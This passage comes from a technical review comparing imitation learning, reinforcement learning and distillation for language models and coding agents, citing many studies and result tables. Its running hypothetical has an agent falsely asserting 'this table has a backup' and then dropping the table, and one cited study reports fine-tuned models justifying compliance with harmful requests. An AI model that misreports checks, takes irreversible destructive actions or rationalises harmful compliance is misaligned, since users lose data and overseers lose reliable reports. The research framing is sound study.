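### "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes"

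Chu and colleagues made the best-known case that learning from reward (reinforcement learning, or RL) teaches something that imitation (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT) does not. In their card game, the model has to combine four cards into an expression equal to 24. The jack, queen and king all count as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model follows directions through city streets. It answers with compass directions such as "north" during training, but has to use relative ones such as "left" in the test. The prompt always states the current rule. Each task has a text version and an image version.

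They first fine-tuned Llama-3.2-Vision-11B briefly, then continued from that checkpoint with either more fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, using the same amount of computation for each. The table shows the share of card games solved and of navigation steps taken correctly under the changed rules.

| Task | Starting point | After reinforcement learning | After more fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
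| Cards, text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Cards, images | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Navigation, images | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |

The pattern was the same for changes in appearance. After training on black suits, the reinforcement-learning model improved from 23.6% to 41.2% of games solved with red suits, while the fine-tuned model fell to 13.7%. On routes in unfamiliar cities, the reinforcement-learning model's score rose from 16.7% to 77.8%, while the fine-tuned model's fell to 11.1%.

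Under the changed rules, fine-tuning hurt performance more than reward improved it in all four rows, and about seven times as much in text navigation. The new rule was in the fine-tuned model's prompt, so the model had all the information it needed. This resembles the student that writes "this table has a backup" when its context contains a negative check result, but differs from the missing inventory case, where the information isn't in the student's context.

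Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, traced the collapse to the training prompts. They used the same card game and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. In Sokoban, a model fine-tuned with the moves "up", "down", "left" and "right" scored zero when the prompt gave the moves new names. The researchers then built a version in which the prompt gave new names but the game accepted only the old ones, and the model solved 93% of the puzzles. The model could still play, but it had learned to ignore the part of the prompt that never changed in training.

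To fix this, they randomly renamed the moves in every training example. They also tried adding written reasoning to the demonstrations. These are the Sokoban results for the Qwen model.

| Training | Success with new move names (three versions) | Success on larger puzzles with two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Moves only | 0% | 19% |
| Moves only, varied names | 84–92% | 9% |
| With reasoning | 22–80% | 28% |
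| With reasoning, varied names | 97–100% | 40% |
| Reinforcement learning after brief fine-tuning | 55–76% | 10% |

For the database student, the obvious counterpart is to vary the facts in the context that determine which sentence is correct. Demonstrations that include many check results, both positive and negative, give the student a training signal for using those results.

The table makes the comparison with reinforcement learning look more decisive than it is. In Sokoban, the model was rewarded for matching the expert's move, not for solving the puzzle, so it was not learning from outcomes. The reasoning demonstrations came from Qwen3-8B after reinforcement learning on the same task, with the wrong answers removed, so the fine-tuned model was trained to copy reasoning that reward had already shaped.

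Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, compared reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on different amounts of data. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems and tested it on twelve other reasoning tasks. Reinforcement learning raised the average score on these tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. Fine-tuning on one correct answer per problem did worse, especially when the answers came from the stronger Qwen3-14B rather than the RL-trained model. But reinforcement learning used eight answers per problem. When the fine-tuning data contained as many correct answers as reinforcement learning had used, about 39,000, most of the gap disappeared. Adding about 98,000 wrong answers closed the rest. A dataset of that size with 90% of its answers from the RL-trained model and 10% from Qwen3-14B did better than reinforcement learning.

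Hou and colleagues suggest that larger datasets help because they include more of the rare solution methods, and that wrong answers help because many of their steps are correct. *Learning from Mistakes* (2026) also reports better transfer to other domains when fine-tuning includes wrong-answer traces. Xie and colleagues found that filtering out failed runs helped fine-tuning considerably, but they measured the trained skills, not transfer. Filtering seems safer for irreversible actions, because a student trained on a run that destroys a table would also learn the destructive command, even though the run may contain sound steps.

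Results also depend on training time. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, fine-tuned Qwen3-14B-Base on 20,480 mathematics problems with long reasoning traces from Qwen3-32B. After one pass through the data, the model had gained little on some tasks outside mathematics and got worse at others, as earlier studies had reported. After eight passes, its score had risen from 44.1% to 63.3% on graduate-level science questions and from 37.5% to 55.1% on programming. Weaker models gained little or nothing from the same traces and mostly learned to write at length. The traces also made models less safe. In their reasoning, models began to justify complying with harmful requests, for example by calling the requests educational. Safety declined much less when the training data left out the reasoning.

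Other results still favour reward. *CEDAR-GRPO* (2026) trained models on the same abductive-reasoning tasks, which ask for the best explanation of some facts, either with an outcome reward or by imitating synthetic rationales. Training with the reward did better on every held-out task with Qwen3-4B and on 9 of 11 with a 7-billion-parameter model. Hou and colleagues' objection about the source and amount of fine-tuning data may apply here too. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) found that fine-tuning quickly creates specialised internal features, while reinforcement learning mostly preserves the original model's features. Disabling a small set of these features made the RL-trained model worse, and amplifying them helped the original model on unseen tasks. For vision-language models, however, *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) proposes closing the generalisation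 gap by filtering the fine-tuning data.

The replies refute the claim that imitation can only memorise, but they don't show that imitation would have discovered the good behaviour, because Lin's reasoning demonstrations and most of Hou's best dataset came from models trained with reinforcement learning. In the database case, a model that didn't have the inventory and learned through reward to run the check would provide excellent demonstrations for the next student.

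### The student's own runs or the penalty for bad ones

Unlike behaviour cloning, reinforcement learning trains on the student's own runs and makes the bad ones less likely. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) separated the effects of these two differences by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on chemistry questions with four methods.

| | No penalty for wrong answers | Penalty for wrong answers |
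|---|---|---|
| Answers from the student | 1–0 Reinforce | GRPO |
| Answers from elsewhere | Supervised fine-tuning | SimPO |

1–0 Reinforce trains the student only on its own correct answers. It preserved the model's earlier abilities about as well as GRPO, while SimPO did about as badly as fine-tuning. This points to the student's own runs as the cause of the better retention. Shenfeld and colleagues explain that training on these runs keeps the model close to the original, whereas training on outside data can move it arbitrarily far away. When they fine-tuned a model on the output of an RL-trained one, it retained as much as the RL-trained model.

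*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) reaches the same conclusion about forgetting, and its tests of retained abilities include two safety datasets. Training on correct answers sampled once from the original model was not enough to limit forgetting, but training on fresh samples drawn at the start of each pass through the data could be. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) likewise found that imitating fresh correct answers shortened a model's reasoning without lowering its accuracy, while imitating a fixed set lowered accuracy substantially.

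In the database example, training on the student's own runs can be enough to remove the guess. Suppose the clone, which asserts a backup for half of the tables, trains only on its runs that lose no data. All the snapshot runs pass this filter, but only half of the assertions do. The share of assertions falls from 50% to 33% after one round, then to 20%, 11% and 6% in the next three. The same filter removes none of the demonstrator's runs, so the share there stays at 50%. But filtering on data loss cannot teach the student to prefer a check to a snapshot, because both always pass.

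There is also strong evidence that penalties improve performance on the new task. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained two Qwen models on mathematics only by penalising their wrong answers, and this often matched or beat full reinforcement learning. The probability taken from wrong answers went to other answers that were already likely under the model. The wrong answers were the student's own, so the experiment did not test whether penalties would work on outside data.

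*Aletheia* (2026) varied the use of fresh runs from the student and the use of penalties in training models that judge code, at sizes from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Adding the student's own fresh runs to plain fine-tuning gained 13.6% for the smallest model and 8.6% for the largest. At every size, a method with penalties and only partly fresh runs beat one with entirely fresh runs and no penalties. For the medium and large models, training with penalties on fixed data gave good results with much less compute.

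These findings are compatible because preserving old abilities and learning a new task are different outcomes. The choice of loss also matters. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) compared training a student on its own runs with training it on runs from another source, while a stronger teacher model supplied the token probabilities. A loss that rewards covering everything the teacher might write gave steady results with either kind of run, while a loss that penalises output to which the teacher assigns low probability worked better with the student's own runs. On harder versions of an arithmetic game, the student's own runs helped under both losses, but the advantage did not reliably persist after later reinforcement learning.

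## Do copied traces drift in long agent runs?

The first view predicts that small departures from the demonstrator lead the student into situations no demonstration covers, where it makes further errors. The third view predicts that such departures become too rare to matter much if the student can represent the demonstrator's policy and has enough demonstrations. Software repair is a good test case because an agent may need 80 turns to search a codebase, find a bug, edit files and run tests, and a program can check the result. Researchers have measured how far students' runs drift from the demonstrator's, and whether training on the states that students reach helps them solve more tasks.

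### Comparing histories turn by turn

*Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (Lauffer, Deng and colleagues, 2025) measured the distance between the histories that students and their demonstrator produce. The students had 7 and 32 billion parameters and had learned by behaviour cloning from runs by the demonstrator, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

1. The researchers picked 10 repair tasks at random and collected 50 runs from each model, with little randomness in the choice of words.
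2. At each turn, they gave the whole history so far (task, reasoning, commands and outputs) to an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of 4,096 numbers. Similar texts get similar lists.
3. For each turn, they drew groups of 10 such lists per model and fitted a Gaussian distribution to each group.
4. They computed the Fréchet distance between the student's groups and the demonstrator's, and averaged over pairs of groups.

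For Gaussians with means $\mu_1, \mu_2$ and covariances $\Sigma_1, \Sigma_2$, the squared Fréchet distance is

$$d^2 = \lVert \mu_1 - \mu_2 \rVert^2 + \mathrm{tr}\big(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2(\Sigma_1 \Sigma_2)^{1/2}\big)$$

The distance dipped until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30 and then kept rising steadily. Runs by a single model also spread out over time, so the researchers compared random groups of the demonstrator's runs with one another. The distance between these groups stayed very low, so the growth reflects a difference between student and demonstrator. The exact size of the growth means little, because ten points cannot determine a covariance in 4,096 dimensions. Only long runs have late turns, so part of the late growth may come from students that are stuck and keep going.

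The distance grew in much the same way for both students, as Lauffer, in *Training Robust Multi-Turn LM Agents with On-Policy Expert Corrections*, points out. Yet the larger one was far more successful. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real bugs from public software projects, the 7B student solved 15.2% of tasks according to its developers, while Lauffer's team measured 36.4% for the 32B student. (OpenAI and others have questioned whether this benchmark still measures coding ability, so its scores serve here only to compare methods on the same tasks.)

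Lauffer notes that a student which makes no mistakes but approaches the problem differently also ends up with a different history. In the database example, one student might go through the tables alphabetically while the demonstrator starts with the largest. Their histories differ from the first turn, but both still check or snapshot every table. Another student might follow the demonstrator almost word for word but write "this table has a backup" about the one table that has none. That mistake would lose the data but hardly change the embedding.

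Researchers have to change the training data to find out whether drift does harm. If unfamiliar states cause failures, adding demonstrations that begin in those states should help more than adding the same number of ordinary ones.

### On-policy expert corrections

Lauffer and colleagues produce such demonstrations by letting the student start a run and the demonstrator finish it. They call the result an *on-policy expert correction*.

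1. The student works on the task until a turn drawn at random between 0 and 30.
2. The demonstrator takes over. It receives the full history, rewritten in its own format, and no hint that another model produced it.
3. The demonstrator works until the task ends. The developers discard the run if the repair fails the tests. They also discard it if it contains the same command three times in a row, or 20 or more file-reading commands in a row.
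4. The student trains on the demonstrator's turns only. Its own turns remain in the context but do not count towards the loss.

In one of these runs, the 32B student had to fix a configuration file checker that did not accept a list of files to skip. It spent 29 turns reading the same few source files in small pieces. Claude then took over, read the rest of the relevant file, noticed that the code accepted only a single string, wrote a script that reproduced the error, and fixed it.

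In DAgger, the demonstrator gives one action for each state, so testing can't show whether that action would have led to a working repair. A correction continues to the end of the run, so its result can be tested, but the method loses DAgger's theoretical guarantee.

The table shows results for the 32B student on SWE-bench Verified.

| Further training | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 31.2% |
| 3,000 demonstrator runs | 36.0% |
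| 961 corrections and 961 demonstrator runs | 39.0% |
| 961 corrections and 2,000 demonstrator runs | 40.0% |

The second and fourth rows use almost the same number of runs and differ by 4 points, or 20 tasks. The 7B student solved about 14% more tasks when trained on corrections than when trained by behaviour cloning. Mixing corrections with full demonstrations worked better than either alone.

These gains support the first view, but they are modest. Sampling error is about 2 points for a score near 40% on 500 tasks. Differences in evaluation can also be as large as the gains. The behaviour-cloned 32B model scored 40.2% when its developers tested it, but 36.4% when Lauffer's team did.

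If drift builds up over a run, corrections that start later should help more. The researchers split the corrections into three equal sets according to the turn at which the switch happened, and trained a separate student on each set mixed with ordinary demonstrations. Students solved 31.0% of tasks after training on switches at turns 0–6, 32.4% for turns 7–15 and 32.6% for turns 16–30. The order fits the prediction, but the highest and lowest results differ by just 8 tasks. There is also little sign that students learned to get unstuck. Among failed runs that never submitted a repair, GPT-5 found loops in 50.0% after behaviour cloning and 53.7% after training with corrections.

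Discarding failed runs can remove irreversible mistakes from the training data. Suppose the student drops a table without a backup on turn 8 and the demonstrator takes over on turn 12. The table can't be recovered, so the run fails its test and the developers discard it. The remaining corrections start only from mistakes that the demonstrator could repair. They can teach the student to recover, but they don't show what it should have done on turn 8. DAgger would label that turn with the demonstrator's choice of action.

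### When the student's own successes make it worse

Lauffer and colleagues let the students attempt each task three times and trained them on the runs that passed both the tests and the repetition filter. The 7B student gained little or nothing, and the 32B student became much worse. Unfamiliar states therefore don't seem to be the whole problem. If they were, these runs should have made excellent training data, because they contain exactly the states the student reaches.

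In a related experiment, the 32B student also trained on the turns it had taken itself before each switch, and its score fell from 40.0% to 31.8%, close to the 31.2% it had started with. The 7B student scored 17% on SWE-bench Lite, a related set of tasks, whether or not it trained on its own turns.

Lauffer attributes the harm to bad habits that can appear even in runs that pass the tests. Some tasks are so easy that an agent solves them despite reading the same file repeatedly, and such a run adds dozens of nearly identical actions to the training data. In the 32B experiments, the repetition filter removed only 45 runs, under 4% of the corrections, but without it the score fell from 40.0% to 36.4%. That drop is almost as large as the gain from all the corrections. However, the filter had also removed the obvious loops from the student's own runs, so something else must have made those runs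 harmful.

This result concerns repeated training on runs from one fixed version of the student, whereas reinforcement learning draws new runs as the student changes and can penalise poor ones. The result still shows that training data can match the student's states perfectly and yet be worse than a demonstrator's runs.

### DAgger with language agents

Li and colleagues tested DAgger itself on software repair, with Qwen3 models of 4 and 8 billion parameters as students and Qwen3-Coder-30B as the demonstrator. In each of five rounds, the student and demonstrator both took some of the turns on 512 tasks, and the demonstrator labelled every turn. In a variant modelled on AggreVaTe, the student took up to 40 turns before the demonstrator finished the run. This variant resembles an expert correction, except that the student also learned from the demonstrator's labels for the turns the student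 had taken.

| Training | 4B student | 8B student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| GRPO | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Behaviour cloning | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| Student starts, demonstrator finishes | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| DAgger | 27.3% | 29.8% |

The scores cover the 466 SWE-bench Verified tasks whose software the researchers could build. DAgger scores higher than behaviour cloning by 4.4 points (about 20 tasks) for the smaller student and 6.4 points (about 30 tasks) for the larger.

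The GRPO row is a poor test of learning from reward because GRPO trained on 293 tasks, while the other methods drew on 2,338. The smaller set comes from earlier work and concentrates on tasks of moderate difficulty, to avoid groups in which all eight attempts fail. The untrained 4B student succeeded in 5% of its attempts on held-out training tasks. At that rate, all eight attempts would fail in about two thirds of groups.

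The comparison with behaviour cloning is fairer but still imperfect, because the two training sets differed in size and selection. Behaviour cloning used only the 684 runs that had passed the tests. DAgger collected up to 2,560 runs and kept every one that ended in a valid submission, whether or not the repair worked, so its data covered more of the hard tasks. The amount of data alone does not explain the gap, because DAgger still did better when the researchers matched the number of training samples for the 4B student. It reached 26% on a subset of 100 benchmark tasks, while behaviour cloning peaked at 20% and then slipped to 19%.

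Tuning might explain some of it. Li and colleagues took their behaviour cloning settings from an earlier project, and Xie and colleagues, whose work supports the third view, found that careful tuning closed most of the published gaps between off-policy and on-policy training. Xie's students also shared a base model with their teachers, whereas Li's demonstrator was a larger model trained for coding. Neither team varied run length while keeping the rest fixed, which would be the most direct test of whether errors build up.

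### A small divergence on the student's own states

Li and colleagues also measured drift, using token probabilities instead of embeddings. They let the 4B student work on 100 tasks and, at each point it reached, compared its probabilities for the next token with the demonstrator's:

$$D(s) = \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s) \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\pi_e(a \mid s)}$$

Here $a$ is a single token. This is the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two models agree exactly. Under behaviour cloning, the divergence fell from about 0.27 to 0.10 early in training, then rose to 0.126. Under DAgger, it fell to about 0.10 and stayed there.

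The first view predicts this rise for a student that sees only the demonstrator's states, but the rise is small. At 0.10, the student gives the tokens it writes about 11% more probability than the demonstrator does, as a geometric average, and at 0.126, about 13% more. This average doesn't distinguish between a harmless difference in wording and a false claim about a backup.

Divergence also predicts success poorly. After about 3,000 training samples, the student trained by on-policy distillation had a divergence near 0.126 and solved 13% of the 100 benchmark tasks. The behaviour-cloned student had the same divergence at the end of its training but solved 19%.

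The types of failure are more informative about harm. Claude Opus 4.7 assigned a main cause to each failed run. Behaviour cloning had already raised the 4B student's share of runs with a submitted repair from 52.1% to 97.6%. Among submitted repairs that failed, 20.3% had syntax or runtime errors after behaviour cloning and 15.9% after DAgger. Edits to the wrong file fell from 23.8% to 19.7%. An agent could notice and correct these kinds of error during the run. The researchers also report that on-policy distillation led to more loops than DAgger, 44.3% against 22.7% of the runs without a submission, but those percentages describe about 7 and 10 runs.

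### On-policy distillation over many turns

On-policy distillation trains entirely on the student's states, so if drift were the main cause of failure, it should have done at least as well as DAgger. In Li and colleagues' experiments, it beat behaviour cloning by only 0.5 points (about two tasks) for the 4B student and 2.8 points for the 8B student. They explain that a weak student's early runs often go wrong quickly, so the teacher ends up scoring text from runs that can no longer succeed. DAgger avoids this because the demonstrator takes many of the turns and corrects the run.

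Several recent methods try to adapt on-policy distillation to agents. *TurnOPD* (2026) adjusts how many turns the student runs during training and gradually weights turns more equally. Under the usual per-token weighting, a turn with a 300-token risk analysis counts ten times as much as a 30-token turn in which the agent drops a database table. On household tasks, online shopping and multi-step search, *TurnOPD* balanced accuracy and training time better than plain on-policy distillation. *ToolOPD* (2026) adds information about the run's outcome and reports better results than both reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation on long tool-use tasks. *ATOD* (2026) notes that reward at the end of a long run can also be an inefficient signal, especially for small models.

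### Reversed exposure bias

Both DAgger and on-policy distillation assume that a stronger model gives good advice when it reads the student's unfinished work. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) question this in *Backtracking When It Strays* because the student's text may be as unfamiliar to the teacher as the teacher's text is to the student. They call the resulting loss of good guidance *reversed exposure bias*.

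In the first of two measurements on reasoning problems, the teacher gave the tokens in the student's text lower probabilities than the student did, so its scores mostly discouraged those tokens. In the second, the teacher's predictions after the student's text differed more from its predictions after its own text as the text got longer.

Neither measurement shows that the teacher's advice was bad. The average gap between the two models' log-probabilities for the student's tokens is the divergence $D(s)$ above, which cannot be negative, so the teacher will seem to disfavor the student's tokens on average even when its advice is excellent. Subtracting a constant from all the scores would remove this effect without changing the expected update. And a competent teacher should make different predictions after different text.

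Wang and colleagues also try to prove that a flawed context drives the teacher towards guessing uniformly over all continuations. They set the probability of every continuation to zero, except for an equal share of a small total $\lambda$, so the probabilities add up to $\lambda$ instead of 1. They therefore assume the collapse into uniform guessing rather than derive it.

Their remedy, MOTAB, is easier to judge because they tested it. The student writes its reasoning one step at a time, and the teacher checks each step $y$ of $m$ tokens. The step passes if

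$$\exp\Big(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log \pi_T(y_i \mid s, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})\Big) \ge \gamma_0\, e^{-\alpha H}$$

The left side is the teacher's average probability for the tokens in the step. $H$ measures how uncertain the teacher is about the next step, so the student gets more freedom where several continuations are plausible. When the teacher is certain and $\gamma_0 = 0.3$, the best value in one test, the average must be at least 30%.

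When a step fails, the program goes back to the point where the teacher's probability dropped most sharply after a step that had passed, and the teacher continues from there. The training example contains the student's whole flawed attempt, a word such as "However", and the teacher's correction.

With Qwen3-32B as the teacher and a 4B student, MOTAB averaged 66.6% on mathematics benchmarks, compared with 52.8% for behaviour cloning and 59.4% for the best version of a method that replaces individual tokens. Removing the step back lowered the success rate on AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems, from 34.2% to 30.8%, which suggests the teacher gives better guidance from an earlier, sounder point.

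But leaving the teacher to work from flawed text seems to do limited harm. In a separate comparison with a 1.7B student, a variant of on-policy distillation scored 32.9% on AIME24, MOTAB scored 33.8%, and behaviour cloning scored 18.8%. On MATH500, the on-policy variant was slightly ahead of MOTAB, at 79.2% to 79.0%. The variant comes from work on fixing failures of plain on-policy distillation, so flawed text might have hurt the plain method more.

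These tests don't cover two difficulties that arise with agents. First, a demonstrator that takes over an agent's run may rely on the student's claims. In an expert correction, a sentence such as "I have confirmed that this table has a backup" looks to the demonstrator like part of its own earlier reasoning, so it may drop the table. Second, going back to an earlier point is harder. A program can easily delete a line of algebra, but developers need a sandbox they can restore to undo a dropped table. Even then, MOTAB's joined text would be misleading, because it would place "However, take a snapshot first" after a command that has already destroyed the table.

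### States that only the teacher reaches

Training on the student's own states also leaves a gap, because the student gets no practice in following good paths that it never starts down. *CoRD* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured this by fixing two sets of states before training, one from the student's own text and one from text in which the teacher had steered the student. The student's divergence from the teacher was 1.5 to 2.4 times as large on the teacher-steered states as on its own. After 40 training steps, on-policy distillation had removed only 15.0% of the divergence on the teacher-steered states for a 4B student.

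Their method, also called CoRD, keeps the loss of on-policy distillation and changes how the training text comes about. At each position it draws the next token from a compromise between student and teacher:

$$q_\alpha(v \mid s) \propto \pi_\theta(v \mid s)^{1-\alpha}\, \pi_T(v \mid s)^{\alpha}$$

The student proposes a token $v$. The program keeps it with probability $\min(1, q_\alpha(v)/\pi_\theta(v))$. Otherwise it substitutes a token that has a higher probability under the compromise $q_\alpha$ than under the student $\pi_\theta$. With $\alpha = 0$, this is ordinary on-policy distillation.

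The student in the database example runs a backup check once in 1,000 runs. Suppose the choice between checking and guessing is a single token, and the teacher, working without the inventory, checks 90% of the time. On-policy distillation can raise the probability of a check directly, because the teacher scores that choice in every run. But at first the student practises acting on the result in only one run per 1,000. With $\alpha = 0.6$, the value used in the main experiments, the check would appear in about 19% of runs from the start.

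In those experiments, the program replaced roughly 6 or 7% of the tokens. CoRD reduced divergence on the teacher's states by 21.7% for the 4B student, and it raised the average score on five mathematics benchmarks by 0.9 to 2.0 points for all six students tested. Chen and colleagues also tried doubling the training steps for on-policy distillation with one student, which did not help. Inserting the teacher's tokens at random positions, about as often as CoRD intervened, left the divergence close to that of on-policy distillation, so the benefit depended on where the tokens were inserted.

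During training, students using CoRD diverged more from the teacher on the states they visited than students using on-policy distillation, but they ended up more accurate. CoRD kept leading them to states where they still had something to learn. Low divergence on visited states can therefore mean either that a student has learned to match the teacher or that it has stayed in states where matching the teacher was easy.

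These experiments used mathematical training text of at most 320 tokens, so the size of the effect in an 80-turn agent run is unknown. The method also needs a teacher that runs the check itself, and a teacher that can already see the inventory would almost never do that.

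## Is the harm in who wrote the trace, or in what the writer knew?

A demonstrator's trace can differ in two ways from what the student would have written. It is in someone else's words, so during training the student continues text that it would rarely produce itself. On the first view, this mismatch in states causes the harm. The trace may also rely on facts that the student lacks, which is the cause on the second view. The demonstrator in the database example introduces both differences, since it is another model and can see the inventory. Rewriting its traces in the student's own words would remove only the first difference, while hiding the inventory from it would remove only the second. Experiments of both kinds exist, though few change only one thing.

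### Small students and strong demonstrators

In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned ten student models on the same 7,500 mathematics problems and varied which model wrote the solutions. In one comparison, QwQ-32B-Preview wrote long traces full of reflection, while Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct wrote short ones. In the other, the solutions came from Qwen2.5 models with 72 and 3 billion parameters. The table gives average scores on five mathematics benchmarks for five of the students.

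| Student | Long traces | Short traces | Large demonstrator | Small demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 73.0 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 53.0 |

Students with up to 3 billion parameters learned more from short traces, and the smallest learned more from the small demonstrator. Li and colleagues call this the *small model learnability gap*. Differences of less than a point mean little here because one benchmark has only 30 questions, so a single answer on it moves the average by 0.7 points.

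Every demonstrator worked from the problem alone, with no privileged information in its context. But the author, the length, the style and the knowledge in the author's weights all changed together. A 1.5-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics had a smaller gap than a general model of the same size, so size can't be the whole explanation and missing knowledge may be part of it. However, the tokens whose rank shifted most during training were mainly stylistic, such as "wait", "But" and "Let", which points to style rather than knowledge.

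Unfamiliar traces still helped in small amounts. The 3-billion-parameter student scored 45.9 when trained on one-fifth long traces and four-fifths short ones, higher than with either kind alone.

### An expert's solution in the student's words

Human experts write for human readers and leave out steps that a reader can fill in. In *Making Expert Reasoning Learnable with Self-Distillation*, Mendes, Park and Ritter (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct directly on expert solutions to 417 competition problems, and the model performed worse afterward. Their method, DAIL (Distribution Aligned Imitation Learning), gives the expert's solution to a frozen copy of the student, which writes a detailed version of it. The student then trains on that version.

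When a model that normally reasons at length has the solution in its context, it tends to mention the solution and correct itself less. For these models, the student therefore proposes each token without seeing the solution. The program keeps the token if the copy that sees the solution gives it at least a set probability, and otherwise uses a token from the copy.

DAIL keeps the problem and the expert's solution fixed but has a copy of the student write the trace. This makes the text more familiar to the student, but the copy can see the solution and so still has information the student lacks. Mendes and colleagues describe the resulting errors as *rationalization shortcuts*, in which the copy knows the next intermediate result and forces the derivation to reach it. In one trace, it ignored the irrational part of a result to arrive at the correct answer. For a database student, such a trace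 might read, "This table is old, and old tables are normally in the nightly backup, so it has a backup." This sounds like the student's own reasoning, but the writer took the conclusion from the inventory.

To discourage such steps, the method adds a second frozen copy that sees only the intermediate results and is therefore prone to jump between them. Write $S$ for the student's next-token probabilities, $T$ for those of the copy with the full solution, and $N$ for those of the copy with only the results. At each position the loss is

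$$D_{KL}(S \,\|\, T) - \gamma\, D_{KL}(S \,\|\, N)$$

For $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, it is lowest when

$$S(v) \propto \left(\frac{T(v)}{N(v)^{\gamma}}\right)^{1/(1-\gamma)}$$

Suppose the next token either begins a justification or jumps to the result. $T$ gives these two options probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, $N$ gives them 0.2 and 0.8, and $\gamma = 0.5$. The best student then justifies the step with probability 0.9, more often than either copy does.

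Models trained by ordinary imitation of the rewritten traces scored well on the training problems but poorly on new ones. The contrastive loss lowered scores on the training problems and raised scores on new ones. With fewer than 1,000 expert solutions, DAIL raised the share of problems that the models solved at least once in 128 attempts by up to 31%.

In one baseline, the student wrote its own explanations after seeing only the final answer, then trained on them by ordinary imitation, and it too got worse. On hard problems, then, having the student write the traces is not enough to prevent the harm. These comparisons come mainly from mathematics, where a checker can separate right answers from wrong ones but does not detect a derivation that was forced to fit the answer.

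### The same answers with different traces

In *TraceForge*, Wang (2026) changed the reasoning but kept the questions and answers fixed. The original traces were 5,000 steps, with reasoning, from coding-agent runs by Anthropic's model Fable 5. Wang trained a generator on conversations by a Qwen model to write the reasoning that leads to a given answer, and a critic to tell genuine Qwen reasoning from the generator's. The generator then wrote new reasoning for Fable 5's answers. Wang trained one copy of Qwen3.5-9B-Base on the original traces and another on the new ones.

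The copy with Qwen-style traces did better on two coding benchmarks, solving 68.3% of the problems in HumanEval+ against 64.6% for the other copy, and 59.5% against 52.4% on MBPP+. The two copies scored almost the same on three tests of general knowledge and reading.

Fable 5 had to reason its way to the answer, whereas the generator saw the answer before writing the trace. If knowing the answer in advance always damaged a trace, the student should have done worse.

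That argument depends on a result that is not very stable. Wang, who offers such traces through an API, ran each condition once. The student trained on Fable 5's traces scored 66.5% on HumanEval+ at step 600, 33.5% at step 1,200 and 64.6% at the end, so the final difference of 3.7 points is small compared with the changes in that student's own score. The MBPP+ lead is better evidence because it held at all five checkpoints. Wang concedes that the comparison does not isolate style from other differences between the traces.

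Another of Wang's students learned from the reasoning and answers of Qwen3.8-Max, the strongest model in the student's own family, and scored only 47.0% and 24.6%. This shows that a model from the same family can still be a poor demonstrator, but it does not measure the effect of the traces alone, because the answers had changed too.

### Letting the student write its own safety traces

*THINKSAFE* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) has the student generate its own safety training data. A frozen copy of the student receives each harmful request with an added instruction telling it that the request is harmful and that it should refuse. It answers harmless requests without the instruction. A separate safety model discards unsafe responses, and the student trains on the remaining responses and their reasoning, with the instruction removed.

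This reduced Qwen3-4B's rate of harmful responses on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, from 38.2% to 9.6%, while its average score on four reasoning benchmarks rose from 74.5% to 77.2%. Qwen3-0.6B's reasoning score fell by 1.0 point, compared with 5.1 points after training on safety traces from DeepSeek-R1, a model with 685 billion parameters.

Lee and colleagues give a reason to expect less damage from the student's own text. Let $\alpha$ be the probability that the student's response $y$ to a request passes the safety filter, let $p$ be its distribution over responses, and let $p^+ = p/\alpha$ be its distribution over those that pass. For any other distribution $r$ over passing responses, $\log (r/p) = \log (r/p^+) - \log \alpha$, and averaging over $r$ gives

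$$D_{KL}(r \,\|\, p) = -\log \alpha + D_{KL}(r \,\|\, p^+)$$

Every set of safe responses thus lies at least $-\log \alpha$ away from the student, and only the student's own passing responses reach that minimum. If 10% of the student's responses pass, the minimum is 2.3. The refusal instruction raises the share that pass, but it also changes which safe responses appear, so the method may miss the minimum. They acknowledge that a small divergence doesn't guarantee good performance.

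Their most direct test of authorship used two models of similar size, Qwen3-1.7B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B. Both wrote safety traces under the same kind of instruction, and each trained on the other's. The DeepSeek student's average rate of safety failures fell by 14.3 percentage points, but the Qwen student lost 22.6 points on reasoning. From an initial average of 64.9%, that loss would leave the Qwen student near 42%, well below the 54% scored by the DeepSeek model it imitated. Because both models wrote in the same context, this is good evidence that authorship matters even without extra information in the prompt, although the knowledge in their weights still differed.

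### Changing the demonstrator under a fixed safety policy

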